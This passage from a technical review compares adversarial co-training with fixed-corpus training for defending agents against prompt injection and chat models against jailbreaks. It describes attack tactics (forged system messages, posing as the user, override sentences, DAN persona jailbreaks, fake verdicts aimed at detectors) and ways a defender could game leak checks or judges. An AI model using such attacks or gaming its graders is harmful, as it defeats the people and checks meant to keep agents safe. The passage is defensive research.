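$$\delta_j = r_j + V_{j+1} - V_j, \qquad A_j = \delta_j + 0.95\,A_{j+1},$$

with $V$ and $A$ set to zero after the last token. In words, a token gets credit for the change in the predicted reward just after it, plus a slightly reduced share of the credit that later tokens earn.

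Suppose each action is a single token and the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 when the defender encounters an injection. The defender ignores it and calls the right tool, which raises the prediction to 0.9, then finishes the task and receives a reward of 1. The last action gets a credit of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The action that ignored the injection gets the 0.4 rise in the prediction plus 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.5. This works only if the predictions are accurate, so CoER first trains the critics alone, for 40 updates on the attacker's side and 100 on the defender's.

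Both algorithms then limit how far one update can move the model. Let $\rho_j$ be the probability of token $j$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\; \text{clip}(\rho_j,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_j\big),$$

where clip keeps the ratio within the two limits. ARLAS sets them at 0.9 and 1.3. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 30% more probable, making it still more probable brings no further gain. (The ARLAS paper prints this formula with a minus sign on only one of its two terms, apparently a misprint.) A penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model restrains both sides further.

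In CoER, each model learns only from tokens it wrote. The defender's context includes the injections and tool results, but the loss excludes them. Without this rule, a successful run would also train the defender to write the injection it had just resisted.

### Cycling and opponent history

A toy game shows how training against only the latest attacker can lead to cycling, and how including past opponents changes this. The defender gives a share $p$ of its vigilance to attacks in style A and the rest to style B. The attack success rate (ASR) is $0.8(1-p)^2$ for style A and $0.8p^2$ for style B.

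Suppose first that the defender trains on a fixed corpus in which 90% of the attacks use style A. The average ASR on this corpus is $0.8\,[0.9(1-p)^2 + 0.1p^2]$, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. At that value, the ASR is 7.2% on the corpus but 64.8% for an attacker who uses only style B.

Now suppose the defender trains only against the latest version of an attacker that is also learning. While the attacker uses style A, the defender moves to $p = 1$. The attacker then switches to style B and succeeds in 80% of runs until the defender has moved to $p = 0$. When the attacker switches back to A, it again succeeds in 80% of runs, so the defender gets no safer even though both sides keep learning.

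If the defender trains on an equal mixture of old and new attackers, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% on either style.

| Training | $p$ | ASR on A | ASR on B | ASR on the fixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus, 90% A | 0.9 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 7.2% |
| Latest attacker only, after A | 1 | 0% | 80% | 8% |
| Latest attacker only, after B | 0 | 80% | 0% | 72% |
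| Equal history of A and B | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Against an attacker who can choose the style, no other value of $p$ does better than the balanced defender's. But attacks from the fixed corpus succeed against the balanced defender 20% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the defender trained on that corpus. A benchmark resembling the corpus would therefore rank the balanced defender lower, which is the wrong order for anyone who expects attackers to adapt.

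The history can start out unbalanced, and the swings shrink as it grows. In this game the best $p$ equals the share of style A in the history. If the attackers so far used A, B and A, the defender settles at $p = 2/3$, and a switch to B succeeds in 35.6% of runs. After eleven attackers that alternate between the styles, six of them using A, a switch to B succeeds in 23.8% of runs.

ARLAS follows this scheme closely. For each of the defender's training runs, it picks an opponent from all attackers saved so far, each with equal probability. The attacker trains only against the newest defender, because Wang and colleagues want it to look for new weaknesses rather than repeat tricks that work only on outdated versions. A drawback of equal sampling is that, with fifteen saved attackers, the defender faces the newest one in only about one in fifteen runs, although that attacker has learned to exploit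 the defender's current weaknesses.

CoER reserves more training for the newest pair. Of its runs with injections, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair an old attacker with the current defender, and 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender. The remaining 10% use fixed templates. Clean tasks make up a quarter of the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues train the attacker against old defenders because their different behaviors give it more kinds of reaction to learn from. In a comparison with one training run per setup, keeping both old attackers and old defenders gave a safe completion rate about two points higher than keeping old attackers only, a difference too small to be conclusive without repeated training.

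CoER also has a shorter memory, because it serves only four saved versions of each role at a time and favours those with high average rewards across seven groups of tasks. An attacker whose style the defender has learned to stop gets lower rewards and may drop out of the pool, after which the defender could lose its ability to stop that style. Rewards also depend on which opponents a version happened to face, so an attacker that faced weak defenders can look stronger than it is.

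The toy game limits the defender's total vigilance, so any improvement against style A weakens it against style B. A real defender might learn to resist both, for example by checking where an instruction came from. The game also has only two styles, and its attacker can use both, whereas a real attacker may never find some styles.

### Where the loop breaks

Experiments confirm that attackers can converge on a single tactic. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang et al. (2026) trained attackers to draw harmful replies from chat models. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks ended up using a single tactic. When the defender trained as well, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. In *GPT-Red*, however, Wallace et al. report that attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks even when co-trained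 with a single defender, so they added many defenders. He et al. instead keep a rolling dictionary of attack strategies and include a diversity score in the attacker's reward.

Diversity is also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues convert injections to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and report that the average distance between them grows during training. At each point they pool the injections of all attackers so far, so the distance could grow even if every attacker used a single trick, as long as successive attackers used different ones. This pooled figure is the relevant one for a defender that trains against the whole history, but it doesn't rule out collapse in the current attacker.

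The loop can also stop producing useful reward when one side always wins. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker on a curriculum beforehand so that the defender does not dominate. The tasks themselves can also cause this problem. Wang and colleagues found that some web tasks were impossible because the page descriptions lacked necessary information, so they kept only tasks that a larger model completed more than 20% of the time. In CoER, the defender reached an injection in only about 64% of the training runs meant to contain a live attack, and the other runs gave the attacker no text to learn from.

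Some attacks are invalid. If CoER's attacker refuses or breaks the required format, the software deletes the placeholder and the defender sees no injection. The 0.05 reward gives the attacker a small incentive to keep writing valid injections even while they fail. It has to be small, because otherwise an attacker could do well by writing harmless text in the right format. Other attacks have the right format but require powers no real attacker would have, such as changing how a search tool presents its results rather than just the text of one page. Training on these attacks could prepare a defender for a threat that doesn't exist, so GPT-Red's training uses programs and language models to detect them and gives them a reward of 0.

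Grading errors do more harm here than in an ordinary test, because training pushes both models toward whatever earns reward. ARLAS detects leaks by looking for exact matches with the private data. A password typed backwards would presumably escape the check, and the agent would get full reward if it then finished the task. The check could also report a false leak when the user's name occurs in the task itself. CoER's programs compare the defender's actions with a specified target, and Zhang and colleagues tested these programs through human review and reference runs for every task. When a checker fails to run properly, they discard the result instead of counting it as a failed attack. They excluded 3,865 of 129,216 training records from their analysis because of this and similar errors.

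Harmful chat replies have no exact target to check against, so a language model usually judges them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* warns that judges which score one response at a time are difficult to verify. A defender might learn to earn high scores from the judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training with one judge and evaluating with another from a different family, and safety still improved on most measures. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come mainly from exploiting a single judge, though two judges can miss the same failures.

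### What an equilibrium would guarantee

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that if their zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

The proof gives an unsafe response a score of −1 and a safe one a score of at least 0, and counts a refusal as safe. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. Suppose some prompt still produced an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. Its equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was in equilibrium.

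The guarantee depends on the defender having refusal as a safe fallback. The toy game has no such fallback, and its equilibrium, with $p = 0.5$ and an attacker that uses each style half the time, leaves an ASR of 20%. In ARLAS, an agent gets −1 for giving up, the same as for a leak, so the last step of the proof fails. In CoER, giving up gets only −0.2. Suppose a defender that continues with its task is hijacked with probability $q$, for a reward of −1, and otherwise finishes safely, for a reward of +1. Its average reward is $1 - 2q$, which is better than −0.2 as long as $q$ is below 60%. The defender would therefore do better to give up than to face an attack that always worked, so such an attack could not persist at equilibrium, but one that worked 30% of the time could if the defender had no better way to resist it.

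The training in Liu and colleagues' experiments also discourages the defender from refusing harmless requests. They treat this as a restriction on which defenders the game allows and write that the theorem still applies. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. A defender that refused only harmful prompts could take its place, but it would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without error.

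The theorem also assumes that the defender gives a fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, so a defender can average above zero on a prompt and still give some unsafe responses if its safe ones score high enough.

"Every possible prompt" means every prompt the attacker can choose, and "safe" means the judge rates the result as safe, even if the judge is wrong. In ARLAS and CoER, the attacker can only write text in certain places, so an equilibrium in either game would not show that the defender resists instructions hidden in images. CoER's attacker also starts from the same model as its defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might find weaknesses that both miss.

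Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee this. A run can stall where small updates no longer help either side, even though a very different attack would succeed. CoER's training records show no sign of settling. From the first quarter of training to the last, the attacker's success rate in runs that reached an injection rose from 29.3% to 39.9%, and the defender's average reward fell from 0.302 to 0.186. The defender wasn't necessarily getting worse, because its opponents were changing too. In ARLAS, the attacker's success rate in test runs against the Gemma agent was 2% when both models were untrained and 37% when both were fully trained, but the final attacker succeeded against the untrained agent in 55% of runs.

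## Same-model comparisons on tool-using agents

Even if an attacker and a defender both improve during co-training, the finished defender may be no safer than one trained on stored attacks. Researchers can compare the methods by training copies of one base model in different ways and running the same attacks on every copy. Zhang and colleagues did this with the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and Wang and colleagues did it mainly with Gemma 3 12B.

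### Six versions of one model

Zhang and colleagues compared the base model with five trained versions. Two were trained only against fixed templates, one with PPO and the other with GRPO. Two more were co-trained, one without opponent history and one with it. The fifth, CoER, was co-trained with history after fine-tuning on demonstrations by stronger models.

The test ran all six versions on the same 1,512 cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The cases were 157 clean tasks, 168 with fixed templates and 1,187 with an adaptive attacker. This attacker came from the co-training run with history. Its weights were frozen during the test, but it could still revise its injections within a run. The figures are averages over three evaluations with different random seeds.

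| Defender | Fixed attacks: ASR | Fixed attacks: safe task completion | Adaptive attack: ASR | Adaptive attack: safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.10% | 60.91% | 41.31% | 39.60% |
| GRPO on templates | 6.15% | 68.06% | 39.82% | 36.90% |
| PPO on templates | 4.96% | 67.86% | 31.03% | 46.70% |
| Co-training, no history | 4.56% | 70.63% | 28.14% | 52.93% |
| Co-training with history | 4.37% | 70.04% | 25.78% | 54.84% |
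| CoER | 0.40% | 78.17% | 0.22% | 76.24% |

In the fixed test, PPO on templates and co-training with history have similar ASRs of 4.96% and 4.37%, or 25 and 22 successful attacks in 504 runs. Under adaptive attack, the co-trained version's ASR is 5.3 points lower and its safe completion rate is 8.1 points higher. The fixed test may make the template-trained versions look more robust than they are, because it uses four standard templates, such as a forged system message, that Zhang and colleagues do not claim were absent from training.

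The adaptive results also show how much each change of method adds:

| Change | ASR | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|
| From base to PPO on templates | −10.3 points | +7.1 points |
| From templates to a co-trained attacker | −2.9 points | +6.2 points |
| Adding opponent history | −2.4 points | +1.9 points |
| Adding demonstrations | −25.6 points | +21.4 points |

Replacing templates with a co-trained attacker lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by only 2.9 points. This comparison comes closest to measuring what adaptation adds, but the difference also includes the effect of stronger and more varied injections.

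The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than the choice between PPO on templates and co-training with history. Training on the same templates with PPO and GRPO gave adaptive ASRs 8.8 points apart, and GRPO barely improved on the base model. If Zhang and colleagues had used GRPO on templates as their only fixed baseline, co-training would have looked far more valuable.

The versions also trained for different numbers of updates: 240 for PPO on templates, 430 for co-training with history and 550 for co-training without history. Longer training on templates might have narrowed the gap. Training length is less likely to explain the gain from history, since the version without history had more updates and still did worse. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total compute used for online training, so the versions can't be compared at equal compute either.

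The three seeds varied only the evaluation. CoER comes from a single training run, and the comparison uses one saved checkpoint of each of the other versions. The standard deviations, at most about one point for adaptive ASR, therefore exclude variation between training runs. Differences of two or three points might disappear if the models were retrained.

Templates are a weak form of fixed corpus. Zhang and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, which was trained on a much larger fixed corpus. Its adaptive ASR was 9.69%, well below that of either co-trained version. But it has a different base model and completed only 13.4% of the clean tasks, so its low ASR may largely reflect a general inability to complete tasks.

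### Long tasks and repeated injections

Zhang and colleagues grouped the adaptive cases by how many tool calls the base model made on the clean version of each task. This breakdown comes from a single evaluation, so its totals differ slightly from the averages above.

| Defender | ASR, up to 3 calls | ASR, 4 to 7 calls | ASR, 8 or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.9% | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| PPO on templates | 16.9% | 32.7% | 44.7% |
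| Co-training, no history | 12.6% | 29.7% | 45.5% |
| Co-training with history | 11.9% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| CoER | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

On the longest tasks, co-training without history did no better than PPO on templates. The attacker succeeded in 175 of 385 cases against the model co-trained without history and in 172 against the model trained on templates. Adding history to co-training reduced successful attacks on these tasks from 175 to 153, which accounted for nearly all of its benefit. It made no difference on tasks of medium length.

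Long tasks may be harder to defend partly because they give the attacker more chances. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one injection per run, the ASR was 20.9% against the defender trained with PPO on templates and 14.2% against the one co-trained with history. Without a cap on injections, the ASR rose to 31.8% and 27.5%, respectively. The co-trained defender's advantage shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 4.4, although its training had included repeated injections throughout.

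Another experiment tested how much the attacker gains from seeing the defender's behaviour. Against the base model, with at most three injections per run, the attacker's ASR was 38.8%. It fell to 29.6% when the researchers removed both the record of the run and the attacker's memory of its earlier attempts. Hiding only the defender's latest behaviour lowered the attacker's ASR by 1.9 points, and replacing its history with that of another task lowered it by 2.8. The record also contains the user's request, so removing it may have hidden the agent's task as well as its reactions.

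Even without feedback, the attacker kept about three quarters of its success rate. Most of its success therefore came from attacks it had already learned to write, and developers can store that text for later training.

Keeping old opponents in training helped the attackers more than the defenders. Keeping only old attackers, as ARLAS does, reduced successful attacks on the defender from 338 to 332 in 1,187 cases. Keeping only old defenders reduced them to 327, and keeping both reduced them to 313. In runs that reached an injection, the attacker trained without old opponents succeeded against the base model 57.4% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the one trained with old defenders and 65.7% for the one trained with both. Zhang and colleagues trained each setup once, so the small differences between defenders could be due to chance.

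### Separating the demonstrations from co-training

CoER's largest gain comes from its demonstrations, in which stronger teacher models complete tasks while resisting attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it matters which attacks the teachers faced and whether the defender was co-trained first. They fine-tuned both the base model and the co-trained model on each of two sets of demonstrations. In one set the teachers faced fixed attacks, and in the other they faced attackers saved from the co-training run. Both sets had 5,760 demonstrations from the same tasks, with the same contribution from each teacher, and every fine-tuning run lasted 360 updates.

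| Starting model | Attacks in the demonstrations | Successful attacks in 1,187 runs | ASR | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fixed | 178 | 15.00% | 58.97% |
| Base | Learned | 71 | 5.98% | 66.98% |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 107 | 9.01% | 65.04% |
| Co-trained | Learned | 3 | 0.25% | 75.40% |

Replacing fixed attacks with learned ones lowers ASR by 9.0 percentage points for the base model and 8.8 for the co-trained model. Starting from the co-trained model instead of the base model lowers ASR by 6.0 points with fixed attacks and 5.7 with learned ones. The two effects are nearly additive in percentage points. If they were exactly additive, the last row would have 178 − 107 − 71 = 0 successful attacks, and it has 3.

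Each change cuts the attack success rate by a much larger proportion when the other is present. Training on learned attacks lowers the rate by 60% for the base model and 97% for the co-trained model. It also raises the safe task completion rate by 8.0 points for the base model and 10.4 points for the co-trained model.

The model in the first row was trained without an online attacker. It started from the base model and imitated teachers that faced fixed attacks, reaching an ASR of 15.00% and a safe completion rate of 58.97%. In a single evaluation on the same cases, the co-trained model with history, before any demonstrations, had an ASR of 26.37% and a safe completion rate of 54.09%. Imitation based on fixed attacks therefore beat co-training alone, even though the test attacker came from the co-training run.

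The base model that learned from demonstrations produced under learned attacks did better still, and it too never faced an attacker that responded to it. The saved attackers had adapted to the teachers, and the base model then imitated stored text. Zhang and colleagues had used online attackers to make a fixed dataset. On this evidence, such a dataset can keep much of the benefit of an online attacker.

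More co-training was less effective than adding demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues continued RL on the co-trained model without demonstrations, six attackers still succeeded in 15% to 31% of the runs that reached an injection. The same attackers succeeded against CoER, which uses demonstrations, in less than 0.5% of such runs.

Part of this gain must come from the teachers. GLM-5.2, which supplied most of the demonstrations (4,662), had an ASR of 0.42% against the same test attacker, close to CoER's 0.25%. But the same teachers also supplied the demonstrations under fixed attacks, and training on those left the co-trained model with an ASR of 9.01%. A robust teacher helps most when the demonstrations include attacks like those the defender will face.

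Two features of the experiment make the benefit of online attackers hard to measure. The co-trained checkpoint had hundreds of RL updates that the base checkpoint lacked, so the 6-point advantage could come partly from RL in general. Another run starting from a checkpoint trained with PPO on templates would have tested this. The learned attacks in the demonstrations also came from the same co-training run as the test attacker, so some of the 9-point advantage may come from the model's familiarity with that family of attackers.

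### Attackers from outside the co-training run

CoER's near-zero ASR rises when attackers get more attempts. Zhang and colleagues used four saved attackers, gave each two tries at every case, and counted a case as broken if any try succeeded. CoER's ASR rose from 0.25% on the first try to 4.97% over all eight, while the ASR of the base model fine-tuned on demonstrations under fixed attacks rose from 15.00% to 23.00%.

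They also froze CoER and continued to train an attacker against it. Over about 70 more updates, the attacker's success rate in runs that reached an injection peaked at 0.59%. The attacker may have missed remaining weaknesses because it started with a success rate of only 0.36% in these runs, which gave it almost no successes to learn from. AutoInject's comparison reward was designed for such cases.

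Other tests used attacks from outside the co-training run. AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on agents over long tasks, provided 949 pairs of user task and attack goal. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each one once if it failed. Zhang and colleagues also tested 1,509 cases with a standard AgentDojo template, in which the attacker poses as the user and says that another action must come first. The InjecAgent column gives results for that benchmark's enhanced attacks, which add a fixed sentence telling the model to override its instructions.

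| Defender | CoER's own attacker | AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 | Standard template | InjecAgent, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41.3% | 37.4% | 20.2% | 22.7% |
| Co-training with history | 25.8% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 17.4% |
| CoER | 0.2% | 14.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Training raised safe task completion on AgentLAB from 37.8% for the base model to 70.4% after co-training and 77.1% for CoER. But GPT-5.4 still had an attack success rate of 14.1% against CoER, compared with 0.2% for the attacker from co-training, even though GPT-5.4 had at most two tries.

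The contributions of the two training stages also differ between the two evaluations. Against CoER's own attacker, the demonstrations accounted for about 60% of the fall in ASR. On AgentLAB, co-training lowered ASR by 21.6 points, while the demonstrations lowered it by only 1.7, or 16 fewer successful attacks out of 949. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 1.7-point reduction is about −1.5 to 4.9 points, so the demonstrations may have had no effect there.

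One explanation is that the demonstrations mainly taught the defender to resist the kind of attacker they showed, while what it learned in co-training transferred more widely. The choice of tasks may also matter. AgentLAB uses only AgentDojo's task suites, where co-training accounted for most of the improvement even against the standard template. On those suites, ASR fell from 13.3% to 5.2% with co-training and then to 2.2% with demonstrations. On AgentDyn, it fell from 31.8% to 17.1% and then to 2.5%, so each stage contributed about half of the improvement.

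The standard template, a fixed text that anyone can copy, also succeeded against CoER about ten times as often as the trained attacker, which had trained for hundreds of updates. The template succeeded in 35 of 1,509 runs, including 15 of the 144 banking cases. The settings differed, since Zhang and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning in the template test, but the trained attacker's result is still a poor estimate of the worst case.

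Zhang and colleagues ran only the base model, the co-trained model with history and CoER in these outside tests. They did not test the PPO-on-templates model or the other three models from the demonstration experiment on AgentLAB. The finding that co-training resists adaptive attacks better than template training therefore rests entirely on tests with attackers from the co-training run. This could bias the comparison either way, because the co-trained defender and the test attacker had each trained against versions of the other.

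### ARLAS and its baselines

ARLAS trained its web agents in BrowserGym, a simulated browser, and Wang and colleagues tested them there on tasks absent from training. They compared the ARLAS agent with the base model and four other trained agents:

- The task-only agent trained to complete tasks, with no adversarial training.
- SPAG is an earlier method that trains models against each other in a text game. Wang and colleagues adapted it to web agents. It pairs only the latest attacker and agent, and learns from stored runs.
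- Co-training without history is ARLAS with only the latest attacker as the opponent.
- Evolutionary red-teaming uses a language model to write and refine injections, while a critic model suggests changes to failed ones. The weights of both stay frozen, and only the agent learns.

The attacker in evolutionary red-teaming has frozen weights, but it keeps revising its injections while the agent trains. None of these baselines trains on a fixed corpus of attacks.

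The table gives the ASR for each agent against four attackers.

| Agent | Untrained attacker | SPAG attacker | Attacker co-trained without history | ARLAS attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 9% | 11% | 55% |
| Task-only | 6% | 9% | 13% | 48% |
| SPAG | 5% | 7% | 7% | 45% |
| Co-training, no history | 3% | 6% | 10% | 41% |
| Evolutionary red-teaming | 3% | 9% | 9% | 39% |
| ARLAS | 3% | 6% | 6% | 34% |

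ARLAS has the lowest ASR against the strongest attacker, 5 points below evolutionary red-teaming and 7 below co-training without history. Co-training without history did no better than training against an attacker with frozen weights, so updating the attacker's weights may do little for the defender unless old attackers stay in training. The size of this effect varies widely between experiments. In CoER, keeping only old attackers improved the defender by about half a point.

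The lead over evolutionary red-teaming is also uncertain. Both results have a standard error of 2 points over three seeds, so the 5-point gap is less than two standard errors of the difference. In a second set of results in the paper, the final ARLAS agent has an ASR of 37% against the final ARLAS attacker, rather than 34%. The seeds seem to be separate RL runs, since the reported error is zero for many pairings of models that had no RL. If so, ARLAS has better evidence about variation between training runs than CoER.

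In ARLAS, the stage closest to training on stored attacks is the imitation warm-up before RL, and it barely lowered the attack success rate. Against the final ARLAS attacker, that rate was 55% for the base model, 53% after the warm-up, and 37% for the finished agent.

In CoER, by contrast, demonstrations were the most effective stage, perhaps because of the models that produced them. ARLAS used Gemma 3 27B as both teacher and attacker, with no adversarial training for either role, so its demonstrations mostly showed a moderately capable model resisting weak injections. CoER's teachers were much stronger, and in its best dataset they faced trained attackers. The ARLAS warm-up's poor result is therefore weak evidence against fixed data in general.

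Results on AgentDojo were much closer. The attack success rate was 6.3% for the base Gemma model, 5.4% for both ARLAS and SPAG, 6.5% for evolutionary red-teaming, 6.6% for co-training without history and 8.0% for the task-only agent. The low starting rate left little room for improvement, and the ARLAS agent had never trained on AgentDojo's tasks.

The agent may also have learned a defense in BrowserGym that was too narrow to transfer. The attacker there always tries to extract invented private data, which Wang and colleagues added because the tasks contained none. An agent could do well by never typing that data, without checking where an instruction came from. That rule would help little on AgentDojo, where an attack may ask for a payment or a message instead.

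With Qwen3 14B, co-training gave no clear gain in robustness. The final attacker succeeded against the trained agent in 17% of runs and against the base model in 12%. Wang and colleagues point out that the base model was already hard to attack. The attacker had also trained against the latest agent, so it may have specialised in that agent's weaknesses. They didn't run the other baselines on Qwen, so all the comparisons between training methods rely on Gemma.

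### Larger and more varied fixed corpora

A fairer test of fixed data would use many strong and varied attacks instead of a few templates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *PIPETTE*. They ran two existing RL attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against undefended models on 560 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDyn. They stored every successful injection and trained new defenders on the resulting corpora.

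The test of these defenders used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks absent from training: ChatInject, a tree search and an evolutionary search. The table gives each defender's highest attack success rate (ASR) across the three attacks.

| Model | Injections from RL-Hammer / PISmith | Training method | ASR with RL-Hammer corpus | ASR with PISmith corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4,282 / 7,132 | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
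| Qwen3-4B | 4,282 / 7,132 | RL | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 / 1,783 | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 / 1,783 | RL | 25.0% | 27.5% |

PISmith supplied the larger corpus for both models, but the defenders trained on it did worse in three of the four comparisons. He et al. suggest that PISmith kept rewording the same few strategies, so the extra examples didn't add variety. The test had only 40 cases, and most of the evidence comes from the RL result on Qwen3-4B, where successful attacks rose from 11 to 19. The other three differences are one or two cases each.

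With the same attacks, supervised fine-tuning gave a lower attack success rate than RL in every comparison. As in CoER, a defender that imitated good behaviour under attack resisted better than one that learned only from rewards. A study that changes both the attacks and the training method may therefore not be able to isolate the effect of the attacks.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy unlike those in its earlier successes. It attacks a frozen model, and the defender later trains on the stored injections, so the training data is still a fixed dataset. He et al. report ASRs of 0% to 10% on AgentDojo for the three models they tested under adaptive attack. They also changed how the defender learns, adding reasoning about the user's task and feedback on individual tokens, so the variety of attacks may not be the only reason for the low rates.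 Still, a defender can reach a low ASR under adaptive attack without training against an online attacker.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a far larger corpus to train WARD, a separate model that reads each web page alongside the agent and flags injections. WARD first trained on 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, and about half of the examples were malicious. The attacks had six types of goal and appeared in the page's code, its screenshot or both.

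This corpus still lacked injections addressed to the detector itself, such as a fake verdict that labels the page harmless. Without training on such attacks, the larger version of WARD caught only 17% of malicious pages on VPI, a benchmark of visual injections, when both the code and the screenshot contained a fake verdict. With a further 21,000 stored examples in its training, half of them attacks on the detector, it caught 100%. The test injections did not appear in the training data. A fixed corpus can thus cover a missing class of attack, but only after its developers discover it.

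WARD's last stage uses an online attacker that records which attempts succeeded and why others failed. Cao and colleagues repeatedly collect the injections that get past the current detector and train it on them. In the final test, the same kind of attacker had ten tries per sample and got past the two versions of WARD on 3% and 6% of samples. On PIArena, a separate set of adaptive attacks on text tasks, the average attack success rate was about 3% for both. Both versions had trained on the large corpus as well as the online attacks, so these figures don't show how much the online stage added. Measuring that for an agent would require giving two copies equal training, one on more varied stored attacks and the other on live attacks, then testing both with an unrelated attacker.

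The test attacker would also need to be strong. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that agents had largely saturated early tests with static attacks by mid-2025. Their more capable attacker agent could still reliably make models follow instructions in tool output, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. They used random harmless actions as the attack goals, so a defender couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous actions.

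## Same-model comparisons on harmful requests in chat

Jailbreak research includes experiments closer to this matched design. Each run is one prompt and one answer, which takes less compute than an agent's run with tools, so a team can train several variants of the same model. Researchers train the defender alone, the attacker alone against a frozen defender, or both.

The results apply only partly to prompt injection, because a chat model can usually refuse a jailbreak, but an agent under injection still has to finish its task. The closest equivalent to that task in these experiments is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as asking for a program that reads public government files rather than one that deletes government files.

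### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, uses a single set of weights for attacker and defender. It starts from plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its intent, or rewrites a harmless one to look suspicious without becoming harmful. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

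A judge model, WildGuard, then labels the prompt and the response as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns reward for safe responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite reward, so it can also earn reward by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. It receives a further reward for keeping the original intent of the request.

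Sharing weights had a side effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled attempts during the second half of training. The three Qwen2.5 models refused in about 0.1% or less.

The fixed baseline uses RL with the same batch settings but trains only the defender. Liu and colleagues report that self-play uses 50% more training samples. The extra samples match the number of attacker turns, since the attacker rewrites half of the requests and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore probably answered about as many prompts in both setups, although in self-play the attacker's turns also updated the defender's weights.

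The larger problem is that the baseline appears, from the paper's appendix, to have trained only on the plain requests, with no jailbreak wording. WildJailbreak also contains stored jailbreaks, but Liu and colleagues used those for testing. The experiment therefore compares training on live rewrites with training on no rewrites, and a defender trained on stored rewrites might have done much better than this baseline.

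The table compares the two methods on five models. Both also trained the defender on 30,000 ordinary demonstrations that the original model had generated, to preserve conversational quality. In each pair of columns, "fixed" is the defender trained on plain requests.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR: fixed | WildJailbreak ASR: self-play | DAN ASR: fixed | DAN ASR: self-play | Harmless lookalikes refused: fixed | Harmless lookalikes refused: self-play |
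|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

None of these attacks adapts to the defender. A program generated the WildJailbreak attacks by applying tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks that users wrote. In many of them, the user tells the model to adopt a persona without rules.

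Self-play has a lower attack success rate than the fixed baseline on WildJailbreak for every model, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On DAN, it does no better than the baseline on the four ordinary models. On HarmBench's stored automated attacks, the two methods are within about two points on those models, and neither is consistently better. The advantage of self-play is therefore clearest on the benchmark built from the same dataset as its training requests.

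The attacker's narrow range of tactics may explain this. When GPT-4o classified about 250 self-play attacks using 35 known tactics, five tactics accounted for 99% of the attacks, including adding context, toning down the request and implying the harm. Persona role-play was not among the five. If the attacker rarely used personas, the defender had little chance to learn to resist them, just as a defender trained on a fixed corpus without style B has little chance to learn to resist style B.

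Models trained with self-play also refuse more harmless lookalikes than the fixed baselines do, whichever model is used. Both effects are usually larger without the ordinary demonstrations. Without them, the WildJailbreak ASR on Qwen2.5-7B is 59.4% for the fixed baseline and 31.8% for self-play, and the refusal rates on lookalikes are 1.5% and 6.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rates are 4.8% and 14.8%. When Liu and colleagues also removed the private reasoning, the Llama defender's ASR fell to 2.4%, but it refused 47% of the lookalikes.

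Some of the smaller differences may be noise. For the Llama model without safety training, the paper reports variation across eight self-play checkpoints of 8.1 points for WildJailbreak ASR and 7.1 points for answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

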